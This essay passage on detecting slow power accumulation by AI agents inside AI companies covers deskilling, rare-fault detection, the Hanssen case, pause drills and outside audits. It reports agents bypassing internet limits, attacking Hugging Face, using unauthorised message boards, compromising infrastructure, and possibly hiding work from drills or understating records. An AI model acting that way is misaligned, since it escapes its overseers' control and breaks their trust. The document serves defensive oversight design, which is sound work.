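New investigators first have to acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI assistance affects learning in 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

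The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill most like an investigator's. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. How people used the AI also seemed to matter. The four people who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, and the four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors averaged 24 per cent. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent and took 22 minutes, slightly longer than the four who delegated everything. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask about concepts.

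The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* points out that the experiment covered one short task with a chat assistant, and that agents could harm learning more because they need even less human involvement. The quiz also came right after the task, so it didn't measure any effect on skills people already had. The finding is most relevant to new staff at an AI company, who may learn how its systems work by asking agents to operate them. They could still use AI to explain a concept, provided they do the tracing and debugging themselves.

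### Faults that are rare or silent

A skilled investigator can still miss a violation because nothing prompts a closer look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes faulty but able to pass the available checks. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the faults that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault and misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several said they had noticed their own inattention only after something went wrong. Slow accumulation resembles the faults people missed because every session ends with the task done.

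Rare targets are also harder to find, as in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for rare targets of 40 per cent or more among untrained people, up to 30 per cent among radiologists and up to 95 per cent among baggage screeners. But the effect depends on the task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that rarity did not increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was easy and people made few errors.

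Most obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including filming people while they search, making them wait before they answer, and showing them which parts of an image they have not looked at. Planting extra targets does work. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays with planted Ts and told the students afterwards where each T was, the students found more of the real ones without raising more false alarms. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, planting mainly helped people find the kind that was planted more often. A second reader may work as well as planted targets, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no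 better than having two people screen each image.

Reading transcripts differs from searching a picture, although similar effects appear when people check email for attacks. The size of the effect for transcripts is unknown, but two practical conclusions seem safe. Rarity is a further reason for people to read minor findings instead of random sessions, since violations are far more common among them. Staff can also plant cases for human readers as well as for monitors. Someone who reads 50 minor findings a week would see about one from the group. Five planted cases would bring that to about six in 55, and someone who finds something most days has more reason to keep looking. The planted cases must cover many kinds of gain, or readers will only get better at finding familiar ones.

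### The search for Robert Hanssen

Human investigators have had to look for a disloyal colleague before. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Soviet and later Russian intelligence on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. In the late 1980s his unit at headquarters studied past claims that Soviet services had recruited people inside American intelligence, and Hanssen gave the study to the KGB. Popular accounts exaggerate his role, saying that the FBI put him in charge of finding himself. The main search followed the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer whose spying could not explain all the known losses. Hanssen did not run that search and spent most of it on assignment at the State Department. But he still had access to the FBI's case database and searched it for signs that anyone suspected him.

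The Justice Department's inspector general examined the case in a 2003 report, *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating the Espionage Activities of Robert Philip Hanssen*. The report attributed Hanssen's long escape from detection to old weaknesses in the FBI's counterintelligence work and internal security, not to great cleverness. Investigators had decided that the spy was probably in the CIA and spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer.

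The evidence that ended the search came from outside the FBI. In 2000 a former Russian intelligence officer supplied material from the KGB's file on its source. Investigators expected it to confirm their case against the CIA officer, but it included a recording of a voice that FBI staff recognised as Hanssen's and a plastic bag with his fingerprints on it.

An AI company should therefore keep its investigation notes on systems that neither the agents nor their copies can read, since a suspect who can follow the inquiry knows when to stop. It should also treat the monitors and AI analysts as possible suspects from the start. An independent channel is useful only if somebody can interpret what comes through it. Investigators solved the case with the tape because people who had worked with Hanssen listened to it themselves. A supplier's bill or a complaint from another company will likewise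 need someone who knows the AI company's systems well enough to see what it implies.

In one respect, the comparison with Hanssen makes the AI problem look easier than it is. Hanssen had thousands of loyal colleagues, and he could not write their reports for them. If an AI company's analysts all run on the suspected model, that model may be writing most of the reports.

### Maintaining a human reserve

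The most direct protection is for people to carry out a complete investigation without AI at regular intervals, such as once a quarter. The investigation has to be small, because a person reading 240 words a minute needs more than 200 hours to read one transcript of three million words, and five people could not finish it in a week. They could instead take a single project and a single month, compare the compute bill with the approvals, use ordinary software to list every credential, and read the passages around anything that does not match. They should write down their own total before they look at the AI's. They would also find out whether the search tools still work and whether anyone remembers how to use them.

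The company also needs some staff whose main job is to read raw records. If reading is an extra task for people with other deadlines, it will be the first thing they drop. Rotating engineers through the job for a few months each would keep the readers' knowledge of the code up to date and give the company more people to call on in an emergency.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI off, and record doctors' performance with and without it as separate figures. An AI company can measure a human catch rate in the same way by planting violations for people to find without AI. The measurement is rough unless the number of cases is large. If people find 12 of 40 planted violations, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂ with the usual statistical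 test, the company needs about

*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

planted cases before and the same number after. Detecting a fall from 30 to 15 per cent takes about 120 cases each time. A fall from 30 to 24 per cent, in proportion about the size of the one in Poland, takes about 850. Few companies will plant that many for human readers, so they can expect to notice a collapse in skill but not a gradual decline. That is a reason to count hours of practice as well, because a fall in those is visible at once.

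These measures cost money even in years when they find nothing. Ten full-time readers might cost a company several million dollars a year. The cost of ten days of OpenAI's AI-assisted search of its own records would pay for a sizeable human team.

### Pauses a company can afford

Detection is of little use if nobody dares to act on it. The harm that responding would cause already deters Schelling's defender, and dependence on AI increases that harm. An AI that a company cannot work without may not need to hide its growing power.

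Suppose letting an accumulation continue would do 100 units of harm if the suspicion is correct, and stopping the agents would do 10 units either way. Stopping them makes sense only if the suspicion is more than 10 per cent likely to be correct. If other means could keep essential work going and reduce the harm of stopping to 3 units, the threshold would fall to 3 per cent. Preparing those means therefore lets people act on weaker evidence, which matters because slow accumulation may never produce strong evidence. OpenAI's research organisation has 5.7 agent workdays for each human one, so stopping all the agents would remove about 85 per cent of its total workdays, though an agent workday may be worth less than a human one.

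In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent in it got around limits on its internet access. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. The pause also covered evaluation, so while it lasted the company lost one of its ways to learn how the models behave. It did not cover less capable models or use without tools, which presumably made the pause bearable.

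A company should work out in advance what will replace a suspected model, starting with the work it cannot interrupt. The table lists some possible replacements.

| Work the suspected model does | Possible replacement | What a drill could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing security alerts | Fixed rules, and staff on a rota | Share of serious alerts that people reach within an hour |
| Searching records for the investigation | Another developer's open-weight model on separate machines, and ordinary search tools | Time to answer a question whose answer staff already know |
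| Repairing essential software | Engineers, with other changes on hold | Time to fix a planted fault |
| Serving customers | An older model, or a reduced service | Share of requests it can handle |

Security comes first because outside attackers will not pause. The investigation comes next, since stopping the suspected model and all its copies may also stop the company's AI analysts. Wijk and colleagues report that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that most of the agents had run on. The outside investigators could still use GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, though some of the agents had run on it too. If the two models had shared a goal, another developer's model would have been a better choice.

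When the agents' power is growing slowly, measures milder than a full stop are often enough. The company could refuse the agents any new access, then withdraw credentials that no current task needs, then cut their internet connection or limit them to reading files, and stop them completely only if their power keeps growing. Each of these measures disrupts less work than a full stop and gives investigators time. The main risk is that agents that notice the first restriction could use whatever power they already have. If investigators think the agents may control monitoring or administrator accounts, the company should start with the full stop.

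None of this is reliable without practice. A company could switch off the agents in one department for a day, then in several departments for longer, and fix whatever breaks. A drill can also reveal hidden activity. Suppose staff stop every approved job on the cluster described earlier, where a machine draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 3 when idle. Any machine that still draws 10 is doing work that nobody approved. The same work would be invisible on a monthly bill. An AI that knew about the drill could suspend its hidden work until the drill ended, so staff should keep the date out of any system that agents can read.

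### The terms outside inspectors accept

Outside inspectors could still check for accumulation independently if a company's own staff had lost the ability to do so. Their independence depends on the terms they work under. METR published the terms of its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability." The companies could not veto the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without explanation, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

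METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The public still learned a good deal from the pilot, including 44 incidents, by The Decoder's count, in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

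The Hugging Face investigation had narrower terms. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. The company could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and others were paraphrased. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in their report. They took no payment and stand by their findings. However, they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

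At around the time of that investigation, METR set out what independent investigators need. The table compares this with what they received.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI selected, and no direct access to its infrastructure |
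| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

For detecting slow accumulation, the investigation's most serious restriction is its dates. An 18-day window suits a break-in but cannot show growth over months. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and that agents continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The investigation covered neither, nor did it cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Because the choice of period also determines the baseline, the inspector of an aggregate check needs to choose it rather than the company.

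### Embedded evaluators and audit laws

Inspectors who stay inside a company avoid some of these limits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded outside evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI, which began its first embedded assessments in November. Evaluators present all year can watch a total grow, learn how the company works, and ask for a record before anyone has prepared it. But they may come to share the staff's assumptions, and the company can end their access if the arrangement is voluntary.

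Embedded evaluators would be much more useful for detecting accumulation if they could read meters and bills directly and draw their own random samples. They could also publish a short monthly statement, in a fixed form, on whether they still had the agreed access. If the statement did not appear, outsiders would know that something had changed, so a company could no longer end an inspection silently.

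A legal duty would go further, since a company cannot withdraw from an audit that the law requires. Illinois's audits start in 2028, and the companies' systems may look very different by then. How well such audits detect accumulation will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own written procedures could approve a check even though an AI analyst had understated its total for years. To catch that, the auditor would have to recompute part of the total from records that the analyst never handled.

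### Inspectors who use the same models

Outside inspectors have as many records to read as the company does, and are likely to use AI to read them. Wijk and colleagues were independent of OpenAI in that they drew their own conclusions and could publish criticism. But their reading of the transcripts was not independent of the agents, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of it. If GPT-5.6 Sol tends to overlook a type of misconduct, the company's monitors and the inspectors' analysts could both miss it, and the public would hear that two separate investigations agreed.

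Another developer's open-weight model would help inspectors, as it would a company choosing monitors, mainly by reducing the risk that the monitor shares goals with the AI it checks. But running it would take a lot of hardware. An inspector who cannot pay a bill like the $400,000 for the Hugging Face investigation has to accept the computing power the company offers or read far less.

Inspectors can still reach some findings without relying on any AI's judgement. Two people with a week at the company could choose 50 machines at random, read their meters and compare the results with the AI's record. They could also add up a year of supplier bills themselves, or trace 30 live credentials back to the people who approved them. A report should state which findings come from people's own checks and which depend on an AI's judgement, and name the model used. Readers could then discount the findings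 that depend on that model if it later came under suspicion.
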